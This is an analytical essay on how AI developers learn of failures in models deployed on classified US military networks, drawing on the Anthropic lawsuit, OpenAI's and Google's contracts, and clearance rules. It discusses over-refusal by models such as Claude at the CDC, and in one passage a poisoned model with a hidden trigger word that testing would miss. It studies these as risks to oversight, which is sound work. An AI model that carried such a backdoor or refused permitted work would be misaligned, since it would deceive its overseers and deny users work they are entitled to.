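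A small sample is much less informative if the customer picks it. In the example above, the engineers would find the common fault within a couple of months only if they could read exchanges from the whole agency. If the fault occurred only in an office they were not allowed to enter, they would never find it. This could happen even if the agency was hiding nothing, because the need-to-know rule keeps engineers out of most offices by default. The objection also applies to control, since nobody can enforce a limit on uses they are not allowed to see, but it is most damaging to failure reporting. The developer could receive a steady supply of reports and wrongly conclude that they covered the whole deployment.

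Anthropic's experience shows how uncertain such access can be. Mowshowitz's *A Tale of Three Contracts* says that its engineers could monitor queries to Claude Gov, but that it is not known whether the contract gave them that right or the department simply allowed it. This appears to conflict with the court's account, in which Anthropic cannot view the department's prompts, though both could be true if a few cleared engineers could read prompts on site and the rest of the company could not. But Mowshowitz relied partly on private sources, and he also wrote that Claude Gov's classifiers could refuse requests, whereas the court record describes a monitoring safeguard that cannot block anything. His account of the engineers' access may also be wrong. If the engineers did have access, but only with the department's permission, the department could have withdrawn it at any time.

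Mowshowitz reports in *AI 158* that OpenAI's position is that its contract lets it send engineers at will, which would be a real improvement. By his account, Anthropic had asked for similar terms and the department had refused. He adds that if the department became hostile, it could still delay the engineers' clearances or find other ways around the right. The contract language OpenAI has published does not mention staff, so outsiders cannot check how strong the right is.

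OpenAI's best answer is that cloud deployment differs from the air-gapped network the Google employees had in mind, where the developer has no presence. OpenAI says it will run its own safety stack in the cloud and have "full discretion" over it. Its classifiers could then examine every request, including those from offices that no engineer visits. Officials could not keep requests from the classifiers as easily as they can keep an engineer out of a room.

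This answers part of the objection, but the classifier results would probably stay on the classified network, so OpenAI would still need cleared people with permission to read them. The two sides may not have settled such details when OpenAI announced the deal. According to The Decoder, Connie LaRossa, who leads OpenAI's US national security policy, said on 4 March that the terms of the safeguards "are still being negotiated". A three-month implementation period was to cover the technical safety mechanisms.

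Amodei's argument about what a model can know applies most strongly here. If the analyst with the phone-location records describes the phones as foreign, the classifier has only that description to rely on. The customer therefore influences both what the software detects and what the engineers see. An engineer who knew the source of the records could correct a wrong description, but only if she worked with the analyst's office.

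Selective access also makes silence hard to interpret. Mowshowitz wrote in March that nobody had complained of functional problems with Claude Gov or claimed that it had wrongly refused a request. He took this as a sign that the product worked well, and the department did seem very happy with it. But if the customer decides which problems the developer hears about, an outsider would expect much the same silence whether the model failed rarely or often.

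### They can report but not stop anything

This claim about control is largely correct. OpenAI's stated remedy for a violation is to terminate the contract, and the company does not say that anyone on site could halt a use of the model. Anthropic did not want to approve individual operations. Amodei wrote in his March statement that operational decisions belong to the military and that Anthropic's two limits concerned "high-level usage areas".

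The power to end a contract is a weak substitute for a veto. Mowshowitz argues that the only real leverage either company has is to refuse requests through the safety stack or to end the deal, and he cannot imagine either of them ending it without giving the department time to replace the model. Anthropic's behaviour supports him. Even after the department labelled it a supply chain risk, the company offered to supply its models at nominal cost, with support from its engineers, for as long as the transition required. A developer that won't cut off a customer that is trying to replace it is unlikely to do so over one disturbing report from an engineer.

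But a report can be valuable even if the person making it has no power to overrule the customer. Most failures are mistakes that the customer also wants fixed, such as wrong translations and needless refusals. Anthropic worked with the CDC to deal with Claude's refusals there, and did not have to stop the agency from doing anything. An engineer who confirms that a model treats people with the same surname as one person can warn the users that day and change the model's instructions within the week.

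Reports also matter for misuse, because they can reach someone who has the power to act. According to Mowshowitz's *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk*, Altman has said he is ready to pull the plug if the department goes too far, but somebody would have to tell him that it had.

This reply does not address what happens when the developer and the customer disagree. The department has little reason to act on a report of something it considers lawful and useful, and the developer may prefer to keep the contract. Reports may also come too late. An engineer may report a bad summary before anyone relies on it, but when an agent searches the wrong database or sends a message to the wrong person, the engineer hears about it only afterward. The report could help prevent the next such action if the agency agrees to change how it uses the agent or the developer can fix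 the model.

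## The case that the customer should watch for failures itself

The Department of War thinks the customer should run the model, hold the records and decide which outsiders to let in, and it does not want a vendor's staff to be able to stop anything. The customer would then look for errors itself and decide how much to tell the developer. Department officials have argued mostly about who controls military operations and much less about who should be told when a model gives a wrong answer, so their reasons apply only partly to failure reports.

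A company with trade secrets could take the same position. A drugmaker's prompts may name a compound it has not yet patented, and the AI developer may sell the same model to a rival.

### The department's reasons

Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, issued an AI strategy on 9 January (Department of War, 2026). He ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. He also wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and systems whose parts another company could replace without the main contractor's help. These orders weaken a developer's claim to any say in how the department uses its model, and probably its claim to have staff on site.

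Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, has explained the fear behind this policy. After Anthropic asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in the January raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, Michael began to worry that a software failure could put troops at risk in the next raid. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) quotes him recalling his thoughts: "What if this software went down, some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened". He also said that a rogue developer could "poison the model" so that it made things up or ignored instructions.

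The fear of a shutdown in mid-operation does not apply to Claude Gov, because Anthropic cannot access a model once the department has it. It applies more to OpenAI's arrangement, because OpenAI claims "full discretion" over classifiers that it will run in the department's cloud, and these could presumably block a request during an operation.

Any developer's model could refuse a request because of its training, and the CDC's trouble with the commercial Claude showed that this danger is real. But the CDC got its problem fixed after Anthropic heard about it. Michael's worry about such refusals is his best-founded one, and it is a reason to report failures to the developer, preferably well before the next raid.

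Operational secrecy is a stronger reason not to report failures. Even a report with no classified facts can reveal what an agency is working on. If the department had complained in December that a model kept misreading Venezuelan street addresses, the developer's staff might have guessed what was coming in January. Someone who collects fifty such reports could work out a good deal about where the military is active, even if each one is harmless by itself.

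Officials also appeal to democratic responsibility for the use of force. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the department's other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Some critics of military AI share the concern. In The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects to companies making wartime decisions that are "ultimately state obligations", including those about a model's guardrails.

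The customer's responsibility for the use of force is a good argument against giving the vendor a veto, but not against telling the vendor about errors. An air force that chooses its own targets can still tell the manufacturer that an engine failed.

Democratic responsibility also requires that someone outside the department can check its work. Senator Warren (2026) complained to Hegseth in July that he had given Congress no meaningful details of the testing and safeguards meant to prevent mistakes. She asked how the department validates AI-generated targeting information and what tests it uses to compare the accuracy of different companies' models. If neither Congress nor the developer knows the answers, only the department can judge its own monitoring.

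Finally, the customer knows best what counts as an error. The analyst who knew that one of two men with the same surname was in prison could see a mistake that no outsider would have noticed. Amodei accepted this in a January email to Michael, expressing deference to the department's expertise. He added that Anthropic's proposals came from knowing its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", which the department knows less well.

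### What is known of Google's classified agreement

Google's agreement to supply its Gemini models seems to come closest to this view in practice. Google's public-sector business confirmed the agreement in April, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*. In May, the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* named Google as one of eight companies whose technology the department would put on classified networks. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reported that Google told Business Insider the deal amended an existing contract.

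Most of the other terms come from a report in The Information. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* notes that the report relied on an anonymous source and that the full contract is classified. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) also cites a source who confirmed the "all lawful use" term.

| Term | Who has stated it |
| --- | --- |
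| Google supplies its models for classified networks | Google and the department |
| The deal amends an earlier contract | Google |
| The department may use Gemini for any lawful purpose | The Information and a source who spoke to Axios; the department's own wording is "lawful operational use" |
| The contract advises against using Gemini to spy on Americans en masse, or in autonomous weapons that people do not properly control | The Information |
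| Google helps adjust safety settings and filters when the government asks | The Information |
| Google has no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions | The Information |

According to The Next Web, the department sends requests to Gemini through a programming interface. This setup doesn't require a Google engineer to be near the user.

Google would still learn about some failures through the reported clause on safety settings. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Nolan that under these terms Google must remove a safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful. To request the removal, an official has to tell Google roughly what the safeguard blocked. Officials would have no reason to make such a request over a fluent but wrong summary, so Google could hear a lot about overcautious refusals and almost nothing about mistakes.

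The department's dealings with OpenAI suggest a similar interest in refusals. A contract document obtained by The Intercept called for models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI says it rejected the phrase, and the department says no active contract with OpenAI contains it.

### How a customer finds errors

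The best description of the department's testing is in the district court's ruling and concerns Claude Gov. Before the department approves a new Claude model for operational use, the department and the outside cloud companies both run security tests and independent evaluations. They give the model prompts that imitate real work and compare its behaviour with model baselines and human responses. Anthropic does not perform or supervise these evaluations and only responds to feedback and requests.

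For example, an evaluator might take 500 old field reports whose facts analysts have since established, and ask the new model to summarise them. The previous model's errors on the same reports would give a baseline, and the analysts' errors would show whether the new model was good enough. If the old model had merged two people into one in 5 summaries and the new model did so in 30, the evaluator would notice at once. The developer could not run this test, because it doesn't have the reports.

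Rare faults are much harder to catch. The evaluator would need to test about 30,000 prompts, each with an answer that somebody can check, to have a 95% chance of seeing a mistake that occurs once in 10,000.

This also limits what testing can do about Michael's poisoned model. The court pointed out that the department had not explained why its tests would miss hidden biases. One possible explanation is that a saboteur could train a model to behave normally until a particular word appeared in the prompt, and an evaluator who didn't know the word would probably never use it. But the court found no sign that Anthropic would do this.

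The department's strategy puts its testing under pressure. Hegseth wants new models in service within 30 days of their public release. He lists "test and evaluation" among the "blockers" to eliminate, and created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not in statute. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That may be a defensible judgement in wartime, but it fits badly with a plan in which the customer's tests replace the developer's view of its own model.

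After approval, the department relies on its users for feedback. Hegseth's strategy calls for "gathering feedback within days not years". It also calls for measures of usage and mission impact, which will largely decide which systems keep their funding. Usage is a poor guide to accuracy, because staff who are required to use a system will use it whether or not its answers are right. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that one official requires his staff to run every product through AI at least once before bringing it to him.

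Users of GenAI.mil, the unclassified platform, wrote tens of millions of prompts in its first five months, or more than 100,000 a day. Neither government staff nor a vendor's engineers could read more than a tiny share of these, but the department can run software over all the logs it keeps.

The customer does have one advantage that no developer has, which is that it can compare rival models on its own work. ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on GenAI.mil on 31 August, as Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported. Michael said in September that users of Maven, the Palantir system that brings military data together, liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. (He was in the middle of a lawsuit with Anthropic, and he was describing preferences rather than error rates.)

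A more useful comparison would send the same request to two models and have an analyst check wherever they disagreed. If only one model merged the two men with the same surname, the error would show up without anyone suspecting it first. This would miss mistakes that both models make, which could be common if their developers trained them on similar text. It is unclear whether the department does anything like this.

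### The embeds at Transportation Command

Government staff can also do the job of a forward-deployed engineer. During the 2026 war with Iran, US Transportation Command (Transcom), which moves troops and cargo around the world, put data scientists and engineers beside the officers in its operations centre for the first time. The technical staff built about 33 apps in the first two weeks, according to *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026).

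These "embeds" worked for the government side. They came from the Joint Distribution Process Analysis Center, the command's own analysis and engineering group, which had previously worked in another building and received problems by email. Some may have been contractors, as is common in such groups, but no vendor had sent the team. Their apps, however, all ran in a vendor's product, Palantir's Maven.

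Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, told them to deliver a basic working version within 24 hours, collect feedback and keep improving it. One tool read incoming State Department cables and summarised those likely to affect the command's work, such as cables about overflight restrictions. Another summarised the past day's movements for the commander in about 15 seconds. A team of four or five people had previously spent hours preparing that summary.

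This is close to the arrangement that worked in von Hippel and Tyre's factories, with users and builders in the same room, and it avoids most of the secrecy problem. The embeds could watch aircraft movements on the wall screens, so they had a fair chance of noticing if a summary left out a late flight. A missing cable would be harder to notice, because people used the tool to avoid reading hundreds of pages. The old team of four or five would have caught some errors by doing the work by hand. Samuelson gave Vincent the number of apps, and some are still in use, but we can't tell from that how often they were wrong.

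### What a customer cannot find alone

Once a customer has found an error, it can partly trace the cause. If a model treats two men as the same person, staff can change its instructions or remove a document and try again. If the error persists, the fault probably lies in the model, and staff can't trace it further because only the developer has the training data and earlier versions that might show where it came from. In the lawsuit, the department itself described Claude as a "black box". An agency using an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, could retrain it if it had people who know how.

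A customer also cannot see what happens to other customers. An agency that finds five merged identities in a year may attribute them to bad luck. If a bank and a hospital each found five as well, a developer that heard from all three would have reason to look for a common cause.

Retraining causes another difficulty, because the developer cannot test a new model for a mistake it never heard about. It may ship the same fault again or make it worse while improving something else. The department can test for the old mistake itself if somebody kept the example, but with a new model every few months, it could keep rediscovering the same faults and working around them.

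### What obliges it to tell the developer

The main reason to expect the customer to report faults to the vendor is that it usually wants them fixed. It is less clear that any contract requires it to. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of documents that The Intercept obtained by suing the department. All four agreements from July 2025, with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, have an "information sharing" provision under which data moves in both directions. This at least allows failure reports, but Biddle's account doesn't describe a duty to make them.

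OpenAI's contract goes further than the others released so far. The amendment of 27 February provides for embedded engineers, who may work at combatant commands and in other "warfighting support settings", so the staffing promise has some basis in the contract. The government blacked out all of the section called "System Oversight" and the text under another heading, which covers the "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement" of OpenAI's models for national security. OpenAI could hardly refine a model without hearing what was wrong with it, so the redacted text may well include a reporting duty. The Google and xAI papers have no oversight section, but the government has not yet released their classified agreements.

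If there is no duty to report failures, the department's use of several vendors may reduce what developers hear about them. Tom's Hardware reports that avoiding dependence on one company is a priority for Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief. That is sensible, and it protects troops if one model refuses or fails. But an office with a faulty model can switch to another more easily than it can write a report and get it cleared for release. The developer would see at most a fall in use and have to guess why.

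The department has even less reason to report uses that it considers lawful but the developer does not want. It would have to volunteer evidence against itself in a dispute that it believes its contract has settled. It has just as little reason to report operations that end badly. Biddle recounts that Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war. Amodei said he did not know.

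## How much failure information has come back

Very little public evidence shows failure reports reaching developers from classified systems. The best-documented complaint from a government customer to an AI developer came from a civilian health agency using an ordinary commercial model. The main evidence on classified use is Anthropic's statement, in its lawsuit against the Department of War, that it had heard only praise.

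Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, worked with the department from 2024 to 2026 to integrate Claude. Many of the relevant facts come from his written declarations about the deployments. The court drew on them in March 2026, when it temporarily blocked the government's measures against Anthropic, and again in its August ruling.

### What Anthropic could see

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude through Palantir in November 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the Department of Defense worth up to $200 million. By 26 February 2026, Anthropic was describing Claude as "extensively deployed" in the department.

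Anthropic could observe almost none of this use. Ramasamy said the deployments included "air-gapped, classified cloud systems operated by third-party defense contractors". Anthropic could not see the prompts or their risk scores, so it could not count how many prompts its own software had rated as risky. It had to ask Palantir whether the military had used Claude in the Maduro raid.

Anthropic did receive feedback from the tests run before a new Claude model goes into service, and most corrections may have reached the company this way. If testers found that a new version merged two people with the same surname, they could tell Anthropic before any analyst relied on it. But the department chooses what to send, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives no example of a fault reported to Anthropic this way.

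Anthropic may also have proposed an arrangement under which it would have learned much more. According to Emil Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either of the two usage limits. Anthropic would then have learned of each of these sensitive uses before it happened. Michael later described this as a demand for an "approval role" in operations, while Anthropic said it had never wanted one and had offered contract language disclaiming it. The department might have objected less to being required to notify Anthropic afterwards, since the company could not then have delayed anything.

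The court's statement of facts does not mention Anthropic engineers working on site. The company did have engineers supporting the department, since Amodei offered in March to continue that support. Ramasamy was answering the charge that Anthropic had a back door into its models, so he had no particular reason to describe what engineers might hear from analysts working beside them.

### How the lawsuit shaped this evidence

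Anthropic's lack of access helped its case, and the company also relied on it in a parallel case in Washington. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that in its April filing there, the company said it had no visibility into deployed models and no "kill switch", and pointed out that the Pentagon could test models before deploying them.

The California court also ruled without a trial. Lawfare noted in its live coverage of a hearing that each side was asking for a final decision based on the written filings. When the court called a fact undisputed, it meant the government had not contested it, which is weaker than a finding made after cross-examination.

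Even so, the evidence that Anthropic had no remote access is strong. In March, the government's lawyer said the department was auditing whether Anthropic could change its models without permission. By the summer, the department was arguing that real-time access was not its "true concern" and that the danger was that Anthropic might poison a future model before delivering it. The department also relied on Ramasamy's account of its testing in its own argument.

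The government won the Washington case on 25 September, when the federal appeals court there upheld a separate designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk under a different law, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in November. In the Clearinghouse's summary, the ruling depended on how much judgement the law leaves to the secretary of war, so it gives little reason to doubt the California court's account of what Anthropic could see.

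### Why praise is weak evidence

Ramasamy said that, outside the negotiations over usage limits, Anthropic had "only ever received positive feedback about Claude's performance" from its government customers. The government did not rebut this. Hegseth said Claude had "exquisite capabilities" at the February meeting where he threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and he did not call its models unsafe or insecure.

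The best reason to take the praise seriously is that the department was trying to show that Claude endangered national security, and examples of dangerous answers from real operations would have helped its case. Michael's memo justifying the designation instead warned of possible problems, for example that Claude might "degrade as new data is introduced" or contain hidden biases. The court found very little in the department's files to support these concerns.

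However, the department had hardly searched for failures. Michael dated his four-page memo 2 March, one business day after Hegseth ordered the designation, which left no time to survey users. The only supporting document from before the order was a contractor's preliminary due diligence report, and the court found no evidence of the alleged risks in it. Any serious failures would probably have been classified. Ordinary mistakes would not have proved that Anthropic was likely to commit sabotage, and citing them would have made it harder to explain why the department planned to keep using Claude for up to six months during a war.

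Some government users surely found faults in Claude. The court accepted that models like it can reflect mistaken judgements from their training data, and a model in wide use for more than a year must have given many wrong answers. Perhaps users complained to a supervisor or to Palantir and nobody told Anthropic. Ramasamy may also have meant the overall verdict of the officials he dealt with, who could have been very pleased with Claude and still have known its faults. That would explain why Anthropic had feedback to respond to during testing, since praise alone rarely needs a response.

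The lack of failure reports is stronger evidence that few failures occurred if Anthropic was likely to hear about them. As an invented example, suppose Claude Gov caused either 10 or 100 serious failures, and both numbers seem equally likely at first. The table shows what Anthropic should conclude if it hears of none.

| Chance that Anthropic hears of any one failure | Chance of silence after 10 failures | Chance of silence after 100 failures | Confidence that there were only 10 |
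| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 20 | 60% | 0.6% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 90% | 52% |

An absence of failure reports is strong evidence that failures are rare if one failure in twenty reaches the vendor, but almost no evidence if only one in a thousand does. Nobody has published this rate for Claude Gov, but it could easily be low, because a report had to get past secrecy rules and often another company before it reached Anthropic.

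Anthropic's annual recurring revenue from the public sector quadrupled between December 2025 and the end of January 2026. If use grew at a similar rate, much of it was only weeks old when the dispute became public. A fault in code that Claude wrote in January could go unnoticed until autumn.

### The refusals that reached Anthropic

Anthropic learned that the commercial Claude had refused some of the CDC's prompts in 2025, and helped fix the problem. The court does not say what the prompts were, but a public health agency has to ask about dangerous pathogens, and a commercial model might well treat such questions as suspicious. The court found no sign that the CDC was unhappy with the result.

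This case shows that a developer can act on a government customer's problem once it knows about it. It is weaker evidence about the value of embedded engineers, because the court says that Anthropic "became aware" of the refusals but not how. A CDC employee may have complained, or a partner company may have reported the problem. Anthropic may also have noticed it itself, because the commercial Claude has safeguards that can detect in real time what the company considers harmful activity.

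How long the repair took is also uncertain. Ramasamy said Anthropic worked "promptly". An email from the negotiations between Amodei and Michael, which ran from December 2025 to March 2026, described the issue as "almost resolved". The court gives no dates for the first refusal or the final fix, so the repair could have taken days or most of a year.

Anthropic probably heard about another set of refusals earlier. Agencies began using Claude in November 2024, and by March 2025 the department had Claude Gov, which can analyse documents marked "Top Secret" and, according to Anthropic's advertising, refuses classified work less often. If Anthropic made that change because early users complained, their complaints led to a new model within about four months. But the company may have expected the problem, since anyone who had watched a cautious commercial model handle sensitive documents could have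 guessed that it would frustrate intelligence analysts.

Both cases involve refusals, which are easy to spot and report. A user can describe a refusal without revealing much about the work ("it won't summarise anything with this marking on it"), and nobody has to establish what the right answer would have been. Wrong answers are harder to spot, and reporting one means working out the right answer and revealing more about the work. The lawsuit produced no example of Anthropic receiving a report of a wrong answer given on a classified system.

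The government later cited the CDC refusals repeatedly against Anthropic in its briefs in the lawsuit. Those refusals came from a commercial model at a health agency, not from Claude Gov.

### Warnings from Anthropic's own testing

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic relied on its own training and testing when it argued that Claude was not ready for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These were Anthropic's most important warnings about military use, and they did not come from the field. One worry, which Amodei had raised with the department, was unintended extra collection that could break privacy law.

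Field evidence about those two uses should not have existed, because Anthropic's terms forbade them. But Claude could make the same kind of mistake in permitted work. An analyst might ask for one foreign official's recent travel, and Claude might also search the records of everyone who had shared a flight with him. Anthropic allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, so such cases may have occurred. With good reports from its engineers, Anthropic could have told the department, at least in a classified meeting, how often Claude had overreached in permitted work. The published account of the negotiations contains no such evidence from Anthropic.

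The next table compares how information about each problem reached the people who could act on it.

| Problem | Who noticed | Who was told | How long it took | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commercial Claude refused CDC prompts, 2025 | Probably CDC users | Anthropic, by an unknown route | Unknown; "almost resolved" during the 2025–26 negotiations | Anthropic, the CDC and partners allowed the uses |
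| Ordinary Claude models refused some classified work | Probably early government users, or Anthropic itself | Anthropic | About four months at most, if complaints prompted the change | Claude Gov refuses less |
| Faults in Claude Gov before approval | Department and cloud-company testers, if anyone | Anthropic, if the department chose to tell it | Unknown | No published example |
| Wrong answers from Claude Gov in service | Presumably some users | Unknown; Anthropic reports hearing only praise | Unknown | No published example |
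| Possible excess collection in surveillance | Anthropic, from its own training and testing | The department, during negotiations | Before any permitted use | The department still wanted the limits removed |

No engineer whom the developer had placed with the customer is clearly credited in any of these cases. Such an engineer may still have helped in some of them, because the court's account leaves out much about who told whom.

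### When agencies stopped using Claude

Anthropic became less likely to hear about old faults after 27 February, when President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. The Treasury had removed Claude by the end of the following week, and State Department officials received instructions to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP". The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the CDC, said it would disable its enterprise version of Claude. If that covered the CDC's access, the agency lost Claude soon after Anthropic had nearly finished fixing it, and Anthropic lost the chance to see whether the fix worked in the long run.

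An orderly departure could have been a good time to collect failure reports. Staff who are moving to a new model must identify which tasks the old one did badly, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Department of War with such a move. The department gave its offices 180 days, enough time to write down what they had learned. But an analyst who expects Claude to be gone by autumn has little to gain from reporting its mistakes to Anthropic. The court blocked the government's orders on 26 March, but it did not require the department to keep using Claude.

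In April, Anthropic announced a newer model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity work. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the company remained in frequent contact with several government agencies about how best to use it, and news reports said that the NSA and NASA had begun deploying it. Officials could report failures in those conversations without an Anthropic engineer entering a secure facility, but the company would still depend on them to notice the failures and be willing to mention them.

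## What secrecy rules and contracts let an engineer pass on

Suppose an AI developer's engineer works on a Top Secret network at a defence agency, where analysts use the developer's model to summarise long translated messages. One analyst shows her a forty-paragraph message containing the sentence "We will not move the trucks before Friday." According to the summary, the trucks will move before Friday. The engineer compares 200 other summaries with their sources and finds that the model dropped a "not" in six of them, or 3%.

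She wants the developer's training staff, who have no clearances, to fix this. She could try to give them:

- the full exchange, meaning the prompt with the translated message and the model's summary
- a detailed description, such as "it drops negations in Farsi messages about road transport"
- a bare statement that the model drops negations in about 3% of its summaries of long translated texts
- an invented passage, such as forty paragraphs of translated letters between two bakeries, that makes the model repeat the mistake

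US rules almost certainly bar her from giving them the full exchange or the detailed description. She may be able to give them the bare statement or the invented passage, but often only after a government official agrees that it is unclassified.

### The agreements she signs

Federal regulations, as published online in the eCFR, require an engineer to sign Standard Form 312, a nondisclosure agreement, before she sees anything classified, except in an emergency. Because the agreement is with the United States, her employer cannot release her from it. She promises never to disclose classified information unless she has verified that the government has authorised the recipient to have it, or the responsible agency has given written permission. The promise covers speech and unmarked material as well as marked documents. If she is unsure whether something is classified, she must ask before she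 discloses it.

The duty of secrecy lasts for life unless the government releases the engineer in writing. If she leaves OpenAI for Google, she cannot describe the message about the trucks to her new colleagues, even if Google's model makes the same mistake.

In its government job posting, OpenAI asks for candidates with access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI), which often includes intercepted messages. People with SCI access sign a further agreement, Form 4414, which is stricter about what they write. If the engineer has reason to believe that material derives from SCI, she must submit it for review before showing it to anyone without SCI access. The agency has up to 30 working days to answer, so she might have to wait six weeks to send the bare statement. If only Standard Form 312 applied, she could send it as soon as she saw that the agency's guidance clearly treats it as unclassified.

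The Espionage Act allows up to ten years in prison for wilfully giving national defence information to someone who is not entitled to it. Another law sets the same maximum for disclosing communications intelligence, such as intercepted messages. Removing classified documents without authority in order to keep them somewhere unapproved can bring up to five years in prison. Fines for these crimes can reach $250,000. An engineer who makes an honest mistake in a fault report is unlikely to go to prison, but she could lose her clearance, and with it her job at the agency.

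### When a description of a fault is itself secret

Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, governs classification. It was still in force in August 2026, when the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the system, issued a notice on appeals under it. Only officials with written authority can classify new information, and only if the government owns or controls it.

The engineer makes a different kind of decision, called derivative classification. According to eCFR's *§ 117.13 Classification*, contractor staff do this whenever they "incorporate, paraphrase, restate, or generate in new form" information already classified, and they must carry the original markings into the new text. She therefore cannot make the full exchange safe by changing the names and replacing the trucks with buses, because the result would still be a paraphrase of a Top Secret message. The detailed description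 has the same problem. It quotes nothing from the message, but it reveals that the agency reads Farsi messages about road transport, which is probably one of the things the agency most wants to hide.

The bare statement contains nothing from the messages. But the executive order also lets officials classify the vulnerabilities and capabilities of systems that matter to national security, and they could have a good reason to do so here. An enemy who knew that the agency's software sometimes dropped "not" could fill his messages with negative sentences. If he wrote "We will not attack from the north" often enough, analysts would read in some summaries that he planned to attack from the north.

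Secrecy makes less sense if the commercial version of the model has the same fault, since an adversary can buy access to that version and test it. A sensible reviewer would probably release a statement about a fault that anyone could find and think harder about one that exists only in a version built for the government. But reviewers often err on the side of secrecy. In *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, a September piece from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Lauren Harper calls overclassification "rampant" and the declassification system "broken".

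The reported rates could also be classified when taken together, because the order allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified facts if it reveals something secret that none of them reveals alone. Suppose the engineer always checks a tenth of the summaries and reports each week how many she checked. If that number rises from 200 to 900 in the week before an operation, a reader could infer that the agency had become very interested in something.

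She could give only the percentage, without the count, but then her listener could not tell how much to trust it, or whether a later version with a 2% error rate is really better. Six errors in 200 summaries and 300 in 10,000 are both 3%, but the first is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1.4% to 6.4%, and the second with a range of roughly 2.7% to 3.4%.

### Challenging a decision to keep it secret

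The order forbids officials from classifying information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment. An official therefore cannot suppress the bare statement just because it makes the agency look careless. This rule gives the engineer limited help, because the messages are secret for legitimate reasons unrelated to the model's mistake. An official who is mainly embarrassed can also say, often plausibly, that the fault is a vulnerability.

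Under the eCFR's rules for contractors, her employer can challenge the classification, first by raising it informally with the agency and then in writing. If the agency hasn't answered in writing after 60 days, the employer must seek help from the government body that oversees its security. After 120 days without a response, it can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. Meanwhile, it must protect the information as though the classification were correct. The rules forbid the government from punishing a contractor for a challenge.

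Hegseth wants new models in service quickly, so the agency might have replaced the faulty one during the four months before the panel received the appeal.

Engineers and outsiders can also ask the agency to review the information for declassification. If the agency gives no initial decision within a year, the requester can go to the panel (ISOO 2026). The panel may then send the case back to the agency for up to another year. This seems too slow to be much use for repairing a model, although it could help someone studying the history of the model's faults.

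A successful appeal might have some lasting value, because the panel's decisions set precedents and agencies have to revise their classification guides to match. If the panel decided that the bare statement was unclassified, the agency would find it harder to refuse a similar statement about dates or place names.

### Which colleagues may hear the details

Cleared companies must follow eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), which is part 117 of the defence regulations. An engineer inside a government building must also follow the host agency's procedures for protecting classified information, so two engineers from the same developer may face different rules on notes, printing and visitors.

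The manual allows her to disclose the full exchange to a colleague who has the right clearance and a need to know. In principle, she can judge that need herself, as any authorised holder of classified information may. But the colleague must need the information for work "essential to the fulfillment of a classified contract or subcontract", and repairing a model may not always qualify.

OpenAI is probably in a good position. Its contract has a heading on refining its models, so a cleared researcher who studies the dropped negations could be doing contract work. A cleared colleague who wants the example for the next commercial model has a weaker claim to be doing contract work, even if he would learn the same thing from it. A contract that lists diagnosing model faults among the vendor's tasks would remove much of the doubt.

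The researcher would probably have to visit the agency. A company needs written authorisation from the contracting agency to send Top Secret material outside its premises, and the destination must have approved storage. The company must also keep an inventory, number each item and have two authorised people destroy anything it no longer wants. The engineer's notes on the 200 summaries also count as working papers, which she must date, mark and eventually destroy.

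Under the manual, a company may normally keep copies of government material for two years after a contract ends, and can ask to keep them longer on the ground that they will assist its independent research and development. So a developer with a secure room could keep the full exchange and try it on each new model, at least if the agency agreed. This would help the developer notice if a fault fixed in one version returned in the next.

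Several other people who could help may not hear the details:

- Foreign nationals on the training staff may not receive them unless the contract provides for it and the responsible agency authorises it in writing. The limited access that the government sometimes grants to non-citizens stops at Secret.
- Another federal agency that uses the same model may not receive them from the company without permission from the agency that classified them. An engineer who sees the same fault at two agencies cannot simply tell each about the other.
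- A parent company or subsidiary may receive them only if it has its own facility clearance. This could matter for the separate OpenAI Deployment Company.
- Lawyers whom the company hires only for a lawsuit may not receive them unless the agency specifically authorises it.

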